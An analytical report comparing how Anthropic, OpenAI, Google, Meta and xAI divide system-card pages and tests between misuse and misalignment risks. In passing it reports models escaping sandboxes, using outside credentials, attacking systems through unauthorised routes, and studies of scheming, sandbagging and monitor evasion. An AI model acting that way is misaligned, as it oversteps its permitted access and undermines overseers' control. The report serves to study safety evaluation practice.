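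Studies of model internals take up 32 pages of the Mythos Preview chapter, more than any other kind of evidence. Fourteen of those pages cover the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signs of this awareness, as they had for Sonnet 4.5, and also measured awareness that the model did not put into words. Other pages cover what happens inside the model when it acts aggressively or covers up wrongdoing. Anthropic reports some of its similar work on Mythos 5 in a separate section on the reliability of the assessment, so the table's 20 pages on that model's internals are an undercount.

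A few pages can represent a lot of work. The card has two pages on a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic ran before making an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to staff. According to *Section 4a*, the wiki's summary of the first part of the alignment chapter, staff from several teams ran about 12 lines of assessment in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviour only later, while monitoring internal use.

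Few pages in these chapters cover work by outside organisations. The Mythos 5 card has three pages on tests by the AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, and another three, in its reliability section, on the institute's findings about whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. The Mythos 5.1 chapter has no separate section on external tests, but it briefly describes an incident during one, in which a testing partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its isolated environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

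The 70 pages Anthropic cut between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 came mainly from specialised studies. Targeted tests, model internals, and the material on evasion and reliability together shrank by 68 pages. The core behavioural audit shrank by only three, so its share of the chapter rose from less than a fifth to more than a third. The Mythos 5 card had separate sections on adherence to the constitution, diligence and decision theory that have no counterpart in the newer card's contents pages.

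### What fills the misuse and autonomy pages

Anthropic assesses two levels of chemical and biological risk. At the lower level, CB-1, a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known type of weapon. At the higher level, CB-2, it could replace the scarce expertise needed to develop a new one. Most of the evidence concerns biology, and in the Mythos 5 card, for instance, chemical results take up one page.

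The combined chemical and biological section takes up 13 pages in the Mythos Preview system card and 14 in the Opus 4.8 card, but the two cards describe different kinds of testing. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported red teaming by experts and two trials of how much the model helped people, one on virology protocols and the other on a catastrophic biology scenario. The results listed for Opus 4.8 come only from automated tests.

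Automated tests can also take up more space than human-run ones. In Mythos 5's system card, the human-run biology evaluations take up one page, while two automated tests take up six. One tests modelling and designing RNA sequences, and the other tests predicting whether engineered virus shells will package genetic material.

In the most recent biology exercise, an example of a human evaluation, participants worked with Mythos 5.2 on one of two scenarios, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the card Anthropic published that November. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report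 had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

The growth in cyber pages came almost entirely from tests of safeguards, which include attempts by Anthropic and outside testers to get around the model's protections. These tests take up four of the 12 cyber pages for Mythos 5 and seven of the 14 for Mythos 5.1. The two earlier 2026 cards have no such section. Excluding these pages, every 2026 card has between six and eight pages on cyber, and the misalignment share is 84% for Mythos 5 and 69% for Mythos 5.1. The safeguards pages therefore account for only a small part of the fall in that share between the two cards.

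The length of a chapter can be a poor measure of a risk's importance. Anthropic decided against general release of Mythos Preview largely because the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Yet the system card's cyber chapter is seven pages long, less than a twelfth the length of the alignment chapter. Anthropic put a more detailed account of these abilities in a technical blog post.

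The autonomy pages also mix different kinds of material. In the Opus 4.8 card, ten of the 14 pages give examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's own researchers, such as by fabricating information or skipping an easy check. The Mythos 5 card has six pages of such examples and two on how staff used the model. Anthropic cut this material to one page in the Mythos 5.1 card, which accounts for most of the drop in autonomy pages from 17 to nine. That card still has sections on METR's external testing, measures of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and the trend in the model's overall capabilities.

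### How the 2026 policy changed the reports

In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as version 3. Mythos Preview was the first model to receive a system card under the new version. Anthropic now also regularly publishes Risk Reports, each of which covers all its models at the time and describes what they can do, how that could lead to catastrophe and what protections are in place.

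The system card has a narrower purpose, which the Opus 4.8 card explains is to discuss one new model and whether it changes the most recent risk assessment. Anthropic does not have to write a new Risk Report for each release. But if a model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish, in the system card or elsewhere, an analysis of how the new model's capabilities and propensities affect its earlier conclusions.

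As a result, the system cards now cover misalignment in the framework chapter as well as the alignment chapter. The Opus 4.8 framework chapter, for example, has a five-page alignment risk update on topics including how a misaligned model could undermine government decisions or research at other AI developers.

The policy also makes it easier for a risk to grow without taking up more of the card. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber evaluations. Yet it devoted less than half as many pages of the card to misalignment as it had in June. Its alignment risk update is only three pages long. Anthropic had already discussed the change in its August 2026 Risk Report, which the count of card pages leaves out.

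Coverage of misuse could shrink in a similar way. Anthropic says it may give less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the model already has the protections that the threshold would require. A model dangerous enough to have those protections might therefore get a shorter analysis than a borderline one. So far, though, the chemical and biological sections have grown, from 13 pages for Mythos Preview to 16 for both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

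### Adding the companion reports

Some releases also come with separate reports, and including them can change the shares. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which runs to about 59 pages. The report considers how a model used heavily inside an organisation might abuse its access, for example by altering the results of safety research or planting vulnerabilities in code. It explicitly excludes intentional misuse and honest mistakes, so all of its pages count as misalignment.

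| Mythos Preview documents counted | Misalignment pages | Misuse pages | Misalignment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card only | 91 | 20 | 82% |
| Card and 20 companion pages on training, capabilities and alignment evidence | 111 | 20 | 85% |
| Card and the whole companion report | 150 | 20 | 88% |

The middle row is the better estimate of testing, because much of the companion report covers other things, including 12 pages on monitoring and security and 11 on specific pathways to harm. Even the 20 pages of evidence overlap with the card, because Anthropic refers readers back to it for some results. Anthropic also removed some text from the public version of the report because it could aid misuse or was commercially sensitive.

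Counting this companion but not the cyber blog post raises the misalignment share. If the blog post were 13 printed pages long, adding it to the misuse side would bring the misalignment share back down from 88% to 82%. Anthropic's companion report for Claude Opus 4 instead described the safeguards the company had introduced against CBRN misuse, so including it would raise the misuse share for that release.

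Anthropic published separate misalignment reports before the new policy's first system card. Its Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 came out on 10 February 2026, a few days after that model's system card. The regular Risk Reports are harder to include because each covers several models and kinds of risk. Assigning a whole report to the latest card would count analysis of earlier models as analysis of the latest one, while leaving it out would omit some of the reporting that version 3 requires.

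### The cards after September 2026

Anthropic has added alignment tests since the Mythos 5.1 card. With Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, the company said it had broadened them to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. It then tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

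The section numbers in Mowshowitz's review suggest that at least part of the alignment chapter has grown again. The Mythos 5.2 card has at least nine numbered subsections on the model's ability to evade safeguards, while the Mythos 5.1 card has four in the equivalent part. Subsections vary too much in length to convert into pages, but the increase is a reason not to treat the short September chapter as the start of a lasting decline.

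## Do other developers' reports show the same division?

OpenAI, Google and Meta have given misuse more pages than misalignment in their main safety reports, the reverse of Anthropic's pattern. The gap has narrowed at OpenAI. Excluding autonomy tests, misalignment took up about 17% of the relevant pages in its 2025 report on o3 and 48% in its July 2026 report on GPT-5.6, compared with 63% to 82% in Anthropic's cards. Several other developers have published nothing on either danger.

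### How the page table works

For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, staff gather evidence on each company and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. For the indicator on dangerous capabilities, staff go through the report on the company's leading model and note, for each risk, what the company tested, how much detail it gives and the page range. The institute explains in the latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), that it relies mainly on public documents, adds a survey of the companies, and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

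The page ranges are therefore citations to the evidence on each risk and were not meant to measure how much space it takes up. They can still serve as a rough count because the institute applies the same headings to every company.

The Future of Life Institute covered seven companies in July 2025. Apart from Anthropic's, the entries were as follows.

| Report | Total pages | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment |
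|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 31.5 | 12–15 | 15–22 | 22–28 | 10 and 30 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 17 | 9–11 | 11–13 | 14–16 | 15–16 |
| Meta Llama 4 | 14.5 | Mentioned, no details | Mentioned, no details | None | None |
| xAI Grok 3 | No report found | None | None | None | None |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | None | None | None | None |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4 | 12.5 | None | None | None | None |

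Only OpenAI's and Google's reports had pages on all four risks, and OpenAI's material on misalignment came entirely from Apollo Research's tests. Meta had about one page on frontier risks, without any results. The GLM-4 report had a page of safety evaluations, but they covered other subjects.

The table needs checking before anyone adds up its figures. For Claude Opus 4, one row puts the alignment assessment on pages 19–48 and another on pages 22–51. The second range is more plausible, because the table also puts the card's other safety evaluations on pages 11–21, which would overlap with the first. Both ranges are 30 pages long (though the table gives the length of the second as 29), so the error hardly affects Anthropic's share. Overlaps between risks matter more. Google's pages on misalignment fall inside its range for AI research, so adding the two would count them twice.

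### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI reported on both dangers before the index existed. Its March 2023 system card for GPT-4 covered weapons and hacking, and an outside group's test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. The December 2024 card for o1 included Apollo Research's tests for scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues its own aims.

The next table treats shared pages the same way as the count of Anthropic's cards. The page ranges for o3 come from the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, those for GPT-5 from the winter 2025 edition, and those for GPT-5.5 from the July 2026 edition, which lists biology on pages 21–28 and cyber on pages 28–34. The GPT-5.6 figures come from the contents pages of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

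| Report | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 20 |

These counts give the following misalignment shares.

| Report | Autonomy left out | Autonomy counted as misuse | Autonomy counted as misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 11% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 33% | 23% | 54% |
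| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 35% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 | 48% | 38% | 58% |

The share rises steeply and without a dip in the first two columns. In the third, it starts near half and rises by only 11 points, with a dip at GPT-5.5. The o3 report already had seven pages on AI research, so anyone who counts those tests toward misalignment will conclude that OpenAI divided its testing fairly evenly from the start. Counting AI research tests this way changes the share by 36 points for o3, but by at most 12 points in any Anthropic card.

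The early figures are also sensitive to small changes because the counts are low. One more page on misalignment in the o3 report would have raised the share from 17% to 23%. For GPT-5, the institute includes sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, which some people would leave out.

The number of pages in the four categories doubled from 26 to 53 between GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July. Some of that growth comes from presentation, because the GPT-5.6 card covers three models (Sol, Terra and Luna) and plots results as curves across different amounts of reasoning instead of giving single scores. Both choices add length whatever the subject, so they can't easily explain why the misalignment pages grew faster than the misuse pages. Misalignment gained 11 pages from a smaller base, while misuse gained nine.

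Seventeen of the 20 misalignment pages are in the card's alignment chapter, and they differ a good deal from Anthropic's. Seven cover the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI tests whether a monitor reading that reasoning could catch bad behaviour, and whether the model can control what it writes there. Five cover simulations in which OpenAI takes past conversations, has the new model write the last turn, and checks that turn for misaligned behaviour. Four cover "metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored, and one opens the chapter. The contents pages list no studies of the model's internal workings in this chapter, though such studies took up 20 pages or more in two of Anthropic's 2026 cards.

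The misuse count leaves out the section on safeguards, which begins on page 69 and runs for at least 11 pages, mostly about stopping people from getting dangerous help. Counting it as misuse would lower the misalignment share from 48% to 38%. About one page of the section covers automated attempts to find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). OpenAI says it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on these attempts, so a single page can represent a large amount of misuse work. The card gives no comparable total for the alignment tests, so this figure can't show how OpenAI divided its computing between the two.

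OpenAI singles out its red-teaming for cybersecurity and biology in the introduction to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), but the card has more pages on misalignment than on either subject.

### Google, Meta and xAI in 2026

Google's results are harder to count because Google spreads them over several documents. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro covers all the frontier risks on page 8 and refers readers to an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro for the details. Counting only the newer card would yield almost nothing, while including the report would mean counting pages about tests of Gemini 3 Pro toward the total for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

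The July 2026 index cites that earlier report for CBRN (pages 5–8) and cyber (8–10). It lists pages 13–15 for both AI research and misalignment, and repeats the cyber range for manipulation, so at least some of these entries are probably copying errors. As listed, the entries cover six pages on misuse and three on AI research and misalignment together, which would make the misalignment share 33% at most.

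Meta changed more than any other company. Its Llama 4 report contained no misalignment tests, but the Future of Life Institute found 21 pages on loss of control in the report on Muse Spark, the model Meta released in 2026.

| Muse Spark report | Page range | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | 15–33 | 19 |
| Cyber | 34–49 | 16 |
| Loss of control | 50–70 | 21 |

The loss-of-control pages mix autonomy and misalignment. They cover how well the model does AI research, whether it might sandbag in dangerous fields, whether monitoring it is reliable, and whether it shows misaligned tendencies. Misalignment's share is 38% if all of these pages count towards it, and would be lower without the AI research tests. The cyber pages are also broader than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because Meta includes tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether it writes insecure code. Even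 so, Meta now has more pages on loss of control than on either misuse risk alone.

xAI's reports are too short for page counts to mean much. The index places Grok 4.1's tests for deception and sycophancy on pages 2–3 and its biology, chemistry and cyber tests on pages 3–4. If page 3 counts as misuse, misalignment's share is 33%. If it counts as misalignment, the share is 67%. xAI reported no tests of AI research ability.

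Four of the nine companies in the July 2026 index have no pages to count. The institute found nothing on any of the risks in the documents for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral's Large 3. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, reported GLM-5's score on a cyber benchmark, but as evidence of its usefulness to customers, not as part of a risk assessment. In the same edition, the institute praises Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about misaligned tendencies, which is hard to reconcile with its empty entry in the table.

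A yes/no count of the three editions gives a different impression from the page counts. It includes Meta's 2025 statements about biology and cyber, which reported no results.

| Edition | Companies covered | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

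By July 2026, every company that reported on misuse also reported on misalignment in some form. The remaining differences are in how much they publish about each.

These entries also depend on when the institute checked. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite having committed to share its results. By winter the institute could cite a card dated 20 August. A count made at release would have included no entries for Grok 4, which later had entries for both misuse and misalignment.

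### Google's separate paper

Google's figures vary more than any other developer's, depending on whether one paper is counted. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card has about two pages of misalignment results, but Google's researchers published the method in a separate 45-page paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which is entirely about misalignment.

Google also published a technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, and the winter 2025 index cites three of its pages on cyber. The table below leaves out autonomy and starts from the later version of the model card, which has five pages on misuse and two on misalignment.

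| Gemini 2.5 Pro documents counted | Misuse pages | Misalignment pages | Misalignment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| Card and technical report | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Card and stealth paper | 5 | 47 | 90% |
| All three | 8 | 47 | 85% |

The 90% figure omits two papers, one from 2024 and one from 2025, on which Google's cyber tests are based. The index cites both without giving their lengths, and including them would lower the share. A research paper also spends pages on background, related work and examples that a model card leaves out, so the 45-page paper doesn't represent 22 times as much testing as the card's two pages.

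The paper is also hard to assign to a single release, because Google used challenges from it again for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting it once assigns the whole method to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while counting it with every release would count the same work three times. The most defensible approach is to report the card's share as the main figure and list the paper separately. Google's misalignment share for Gemini 2.5 Pro is then 29% in both the preview card and the later one.

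### GPT-6 Astra

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's newest flagship and is dated 3 September, is a web page without page numbers. It has to be counted in words or sections, so Astra can't be placed in the same series as the earlier reports. OpenAI also keeps changing the card. It rewrote parts of the alignment section on 9 September, added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, and added another on its always-on agents a week later. Any count of the card should therefore state the date of the version used.

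OpenAI opens both recent cards with a numbered list of the most important points about safety. Only the first of the six points for GPT-5.6 mentions misaligned behaviour, and that point also covers cyber capability. The other five concern safeguards against misuse and the benefits of wide access for people defending computer systems. Three of the seven points for Astra are entirely about misalignment: the model's improved alignment, the monitoring of its behaviour in use, and a decline in how well monitors can read its reasoning. Two others cover both misuse and misalignment, and the remaining two concern jailbreaks and harmful or high-risk requests. The lists reflect what OpenAI wants readers to notice, so they are weaker evidence about testing than a page count, but the change in two months is large.

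The body of the card changed as well. OpenAI says it developed new alignment evaluations and expanded existing ones before the launch. Monitorability, which was part of the alignment chapter for GPT-5.6, now has its own chapter. OpenAI ran its simulation of internal coding work on 54,218 tasks and looked for 11 categories of misaligned behaviour, up from six. Some of these changes resulted from the Hugging Face incident in July. In one new evaluation, researchers gave models extremely hard hacking challenges and planted a second, unauthorised route to the answer in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra did so in none.

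That evaluation uses the materials of a misuse test to study misalignment, and OpenAI puts it in the alignment chapter. OpenAI also connects the two risks when it describes its cyber safeguards. Astra is the first model it has rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and OpenAI says it strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". Counting every page on cyber safeguards as misuse would overlook that they are also meant to protect against misalignment.

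Including OpenAI's other documents with the card would change the count in different ways. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) opens with the same text as the card, so including it would count that text twice. A post from before the launch would raise the misuse share, because OpenAI used it to describe its assessment of Astra's cyber capabilities and left the details of alignment testing for the card. The card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in biology, would also raise the misuse share. Counted on its own, it would show heavy misuse testing and hardly any for misalignment, but OpenAI omitted results for the model's other capabilities because they were comparable to those of GPT-5.5, which it had covered in the GPT-5.5 card.

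### What the safety frameworks track

Much of the difference between developers' reports comes from their safety frameworks, because a developer has to report whether a new model has reached the levels its framework sets. California's SB 53 reinforces this connection by requiring large developers to summarise, when they release a new frontier model, the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their own frameworks. A developer that leaves a risk out of its framework has less reason to give that risk a section in its report.

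The frameworks resemble one another on misuse and differ on the rest.

| Developer | Misuse | Autonomy | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tracks biology and chemistry, and cyber | Tracks AI self-improvement | Lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories, outside the tracked list |
| Google DeepMind | Sets levels for CBRN and cyber | Sets levels for AI research | Sets levels for "instrumental reasoning", but calls the area exploratory |
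| Meta | Rates chemistry and biology, and cyber | Includes it in loss of control | Rates loss of control as a whole |
| xAI | Assesses "abuse potential" and dual-use capabilities | No tests reported for Grok 4.1 | Assesses deception and manipulation as "concerning propensities", with no formal level |

Google's levels for instrumental reasoning cover the abilities a model would need to undermine human control. Google has set no explicit criteria for deciding whether these risks are acceptable, because it considers the research too young. It also has an exploratory level for manipulation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, found that Google was the only one of 12 companies whose framework covered all of CBRN, cyber, manipulation and AI research. Nine of the 12 tracked between two and four risk areas, and few explained why they had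 left others out. Cohere was an exception, saying it excluded autonomy and self-replication because studies of whether such capabilities will lead to harm lack mature methods and clear threat models.

A developer's framework predicts its misuse pages well. OpenAI's three tracked categories have 11 pages each in the GPT-5.6 card, and Meta's report follows the three risks it rates. The four companies without pages in the July 2026 index also have no published framework. Mistral and Zhipu AI had promised one at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, while DeepSeek and Alibaba had not.

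Three of those four companies are Chinese, and they work under different rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national regulation or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological and chemical weapons, malicious software, deception and self-replication as dangers, but it only requires companies to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks. If companies adopted it as written, their reports would add pages on misuse but few on misalignment.

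The frameworks explain much less of the misalignment coverage. Only three of the 20 misalignment pages in the GPT-5.6 card are in the chapter on OpenAI's framework. The other 17 are in an alignment chapter that covers no tracked category, so OpenAI could shorten or drop it without leaving a tracked risk unreported. This makes misalignment coverage easier to cut than the misuse pages, which OpenAI has to produce as long as it tracks those risks.

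SaferAI's researchers also found a gap in what companies plan to do about the results. Across the 12 frameworks, measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and companies typically described open research directions instead of plans. The study used the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the 2026 rewrite. Practice can also move ahead of such documents. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misalignment whenever the model uses tools, both inside the company and when customers use it.

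## Does counting tests instead of pages change the answer?

Changing the unit of counting can change the misalignment share more than any of the coding rules did. In Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, misalignment accounts for 29% of the relevant pages, 60% of the named tests, and less than 1% of the individual tasks and questions. Other developers' shares also change, though not all in the same direction.

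### Four units that people call a test

The smallest unit is the question, a single gradable item, such as one of the 322 in the Virology Capabilities Test. A task, which developers often call a challenge, requires the model to achieve something over several steps, such as breaking into a practice server. A suite is a collection of questions or tasks with a common purpose. A named evaluation is anything that a developer names and reports a separate result for, so it may be a whole suite, part of one, or a single task.

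The number of cyber tests Google ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on what counts as one test. The Future of Life Institute lists two suites. The first has three parts: 13 in-house "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text; 13 challenges from the training platform Hack The Box; and three challenges on detecting vulnerabilities. The second has 50 challenges in four categories, such as reconnaissance and tool development. Someone could count these as two tests (the suites), four (the parts of the first suite and the whole second one), seven (the parts and the categories) or 79 (the challenges).

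Databases of evaluations don't yet show whether counting tests instead of pages changes the answer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed system for reporting evaluations, has a page showing how many models and benchmarks each of 35 developers has reported. But the risk category is an optional field in its benchmark template, so readers can't rely on that field to divide the totals between misuse and misalignment.

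### Gemini 2.5 Pro in every unit

The table below counts the tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro from the July 2025 listing. The page ranges are given as listed and overlap slightly.

| Unit | Biology and other CBRN | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Suites and separate assessments | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Named evaluations | 4 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Tasks | – | 79 | Up to 7 | 12 |
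| Questions | At least 1,681 | – | – | – |

Misalignment has the fewest pages of the four risks but the most named evaluations. Five of its 12 tests cover stealth, meaning getting around oversight, and the other seven cover situational awareness. Cyber has the most tasks. For biology, Google reported three public benchmarks and an open-ended expert assessment that also covered radiological and nuclear risks. One of the benchmarks, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, so biology easily comes first when counting questions.

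Misalignment leads in named evaluations, with 60%, because the two risks are counted at different levels. Its 12 tests are individual challenges within two suites, while the cyber count covers only suites and their parts. Counting both at the same level is fairer. Each risk has two suites, and cyber has 79 individual challenges to misalignment's 12.

Combining tasks and questions in one count is harder to defend. The share of less than 1% comes from giving every item equal weight, but a multiple-choice question demands very different work from the model and the tester than a challenge that requires the model to cover its tracks over many steps.

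The 12 tests measure ability, not tendency, so counting only propensity tests would give Google zero. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition lists four stealth challenges and 11 on situational awareness for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a net increase of three. It also lists outside testers who examined, among other things, the model's propensity for sabotage in simulated AI research. Another addition is an automated search for sandbagging that covers every risk area. Because this search checks whether Google can trust its misuse results, assigning it to either misuse or misalignment would be arbitrary.

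### Claude Opus 4 and o3

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 listing allows the same count for Anthropic and OpenAI. Both share columns leave out AI research.

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment | Misalignment share of named tests | Misalignment share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 60% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 14 | 45% | 57–60% |
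| o3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 33% | 17% |

Anthropic has the highest misalignment share by pages, but Google has the highest by named tests. The page share for Opus 4 is a range because the listed pages for biology and AI research overlap.

The 14 misalignment entries for Opus 4 are topics in its alignment assessment, such as hidden goals, self-preservation and reward seeking, not individual tests like the virology exam. If the whole assessment counts as one evaluation and Apollo Research's external tests as another, the misalignment share falls from 45% to 11%. Two of the topics, susceptibility to jailbreaks and excessive compliance with harmful instructions from an operator, could instead count as misuse, which would make the share 39%.

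OpenAI's three misalignment entries for o3 are Apollo's tests of strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

The comparison of cyber testing also depends on the level at which tests are counted. Anthropic reported separate results for web exploitation, cryptography and three other kinds of hacking challenge, and each counts as a named evaluation. OpenAI tested much the same skills with one set of 100 challenges, which counts once. Anthropic did more than three times as much cyber testing as OpenAI when measured by named evaluations, but almost the same amount when measured by tasks (100 for Opus 4 and 102 for o3).

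### Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5

The newer models have larger test suites and more outside testers. This table covers only the tests the developers ran or commissioned, as the Future of Life Institute lists them.

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment | Misalignment share, AI research left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 21% |

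Four of Anthropic's seven misalignment tests measure covert abilities, such as carrying out a hidden side task. The other three examine behaviour: the alignment audits, a check for deception when researchers alter how realistic a test seems to the model, and a review of early use inside the company. The audits count as one test here, even though the automated audit alone fills 17 pages of the card for Opus 4.8, the next model in the series.

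For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested for deception on prompts typical of ChatGPT, replayed internal coding work to look for misaligned behaviour, and studied the model's written reasoning. These three evaluations are broad, while its biology tests are narrower and more numerous, so misalignment's share of tests is about half its share of pages (41%). For o3, misalignment's share of tests was roughly double its share of pages, so a single conversion factor wouldn't work even for one developer.

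Including outside tests makes little difference to these shares. Adding one entry for each risk that each outside organisation tested gives 44% for Opus 4.7 and 20% for GPT-5.5.

Some of the AI research tests are less important than the table implies. Anthropic ran six task-based evaluations of Opus 4.7 but did not use them to decide whether the model had reached the AI research level in its safety framework. It relied instead on the trend in the model's overall capabilities and the judgment of the official responsible for the framework. One OpenAI suite of 41 bugs from research experiments also has six tasks in which the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour. These six tasks measure whether GPT-5.5 could help with alignment research, but they provide little evidence about whether the model is itself misaligned.

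Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.7, Anthropic's cyber section shrank from seven pages to five, and the number of named evaluations fell from seven to four, including a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. But the number of tasks rose from 100 to almost 1,600, because Anthropic adopted CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities. Anthropic had reason to change its tests, since leading models could already solve nearly all the older capture-the-flag challenges, but a chart of cyber tasks would show a sixteenfold increase that came almost entirely from one suite.

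Misalignment tests can also produce large totals. OpenAI's coding simulation for GPT-6 Astra, for example, had 54,218 tasks. Counting tasks mostly gives more weight to tests that a developer can automate, whether they address misuse or misalignment.

### What Bench-2-CoP counted

*Bench-2-CoP*, published in August 2025, is the largest count of questions. Prandi and colleagues reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to find the benchmarks these companies used most. They left out pure tests of coding and mathematics and chose five of the rest. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, which did not appear in any of the companies' documents, to see whether a newer test written by experts would fit the EU's code better.

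| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Questions labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 115,700 | 317 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 | 160 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense reasoning | 10,962 | 30 |
| Big Bench Hard | Varied tasks that models find difficult | 6,511 | 30 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 2,500 | 30 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 790 | 30 |
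| Total | | 194,955 | 597 |

There were too many questions to label by hand, so the researchers used a language model. Experts in AI safety, ethics and regulation first labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities from the code, using more than one label where needed. The researchers then compared three models' labels with the experts' labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, and the researchers used it to classify the whole collection.

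The shares for hallucination (61.6%), unreliable performance (31.2%) and discriminatory bias (17.2%) are averages across the six benchmarks. They add up to more than 100% because of the multiple labels, so they don't divide the testing into separate parts. Averaging also gives TruthfulQA's 790 questions as much weight as MMLU's 115,700.

The raw totals are even more lopsided. More than 100,000 questions received the hallucination label, compared with 31 for offensive cyber skills, 17 for CBRN and five for autonomy. No questions received labels for evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research, or for the propensities to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems.

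Most of the hallucination total comes from MMLU, because the classifier counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing an answer with making one up. They also found that most of the 813 questions labelled as misalignment tested knowledge of ethical theories, which a model can have while still behaving badly. Many of the questions came from philosophy exams.

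### How much Bench-2-CoP proves

The agreement scores are good, but they mainly describe the common categories. MMLU and BBQ supplied 80% of the sample. If CBRN questions are as rare as the classifier found, a random sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the check can't show how reliably the model recognises them. Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for classification errors to explain. That is probably right for MMLU and BBQ, since a general-knowledge exam and a bias test weren't designed to measure self-replication.

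The results for Humanity's Last Exam are more doubtful. The classifier labelled 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions as testing the tendency to use capabilities harmfully, 1,852 as testing hallucination and 1,855 as testing reliability. The near-identical figures suggest that it gave all three labels to the same questions. An exam question rarely gives a model a chance to do harm, and people had checked only 30 of its questions.

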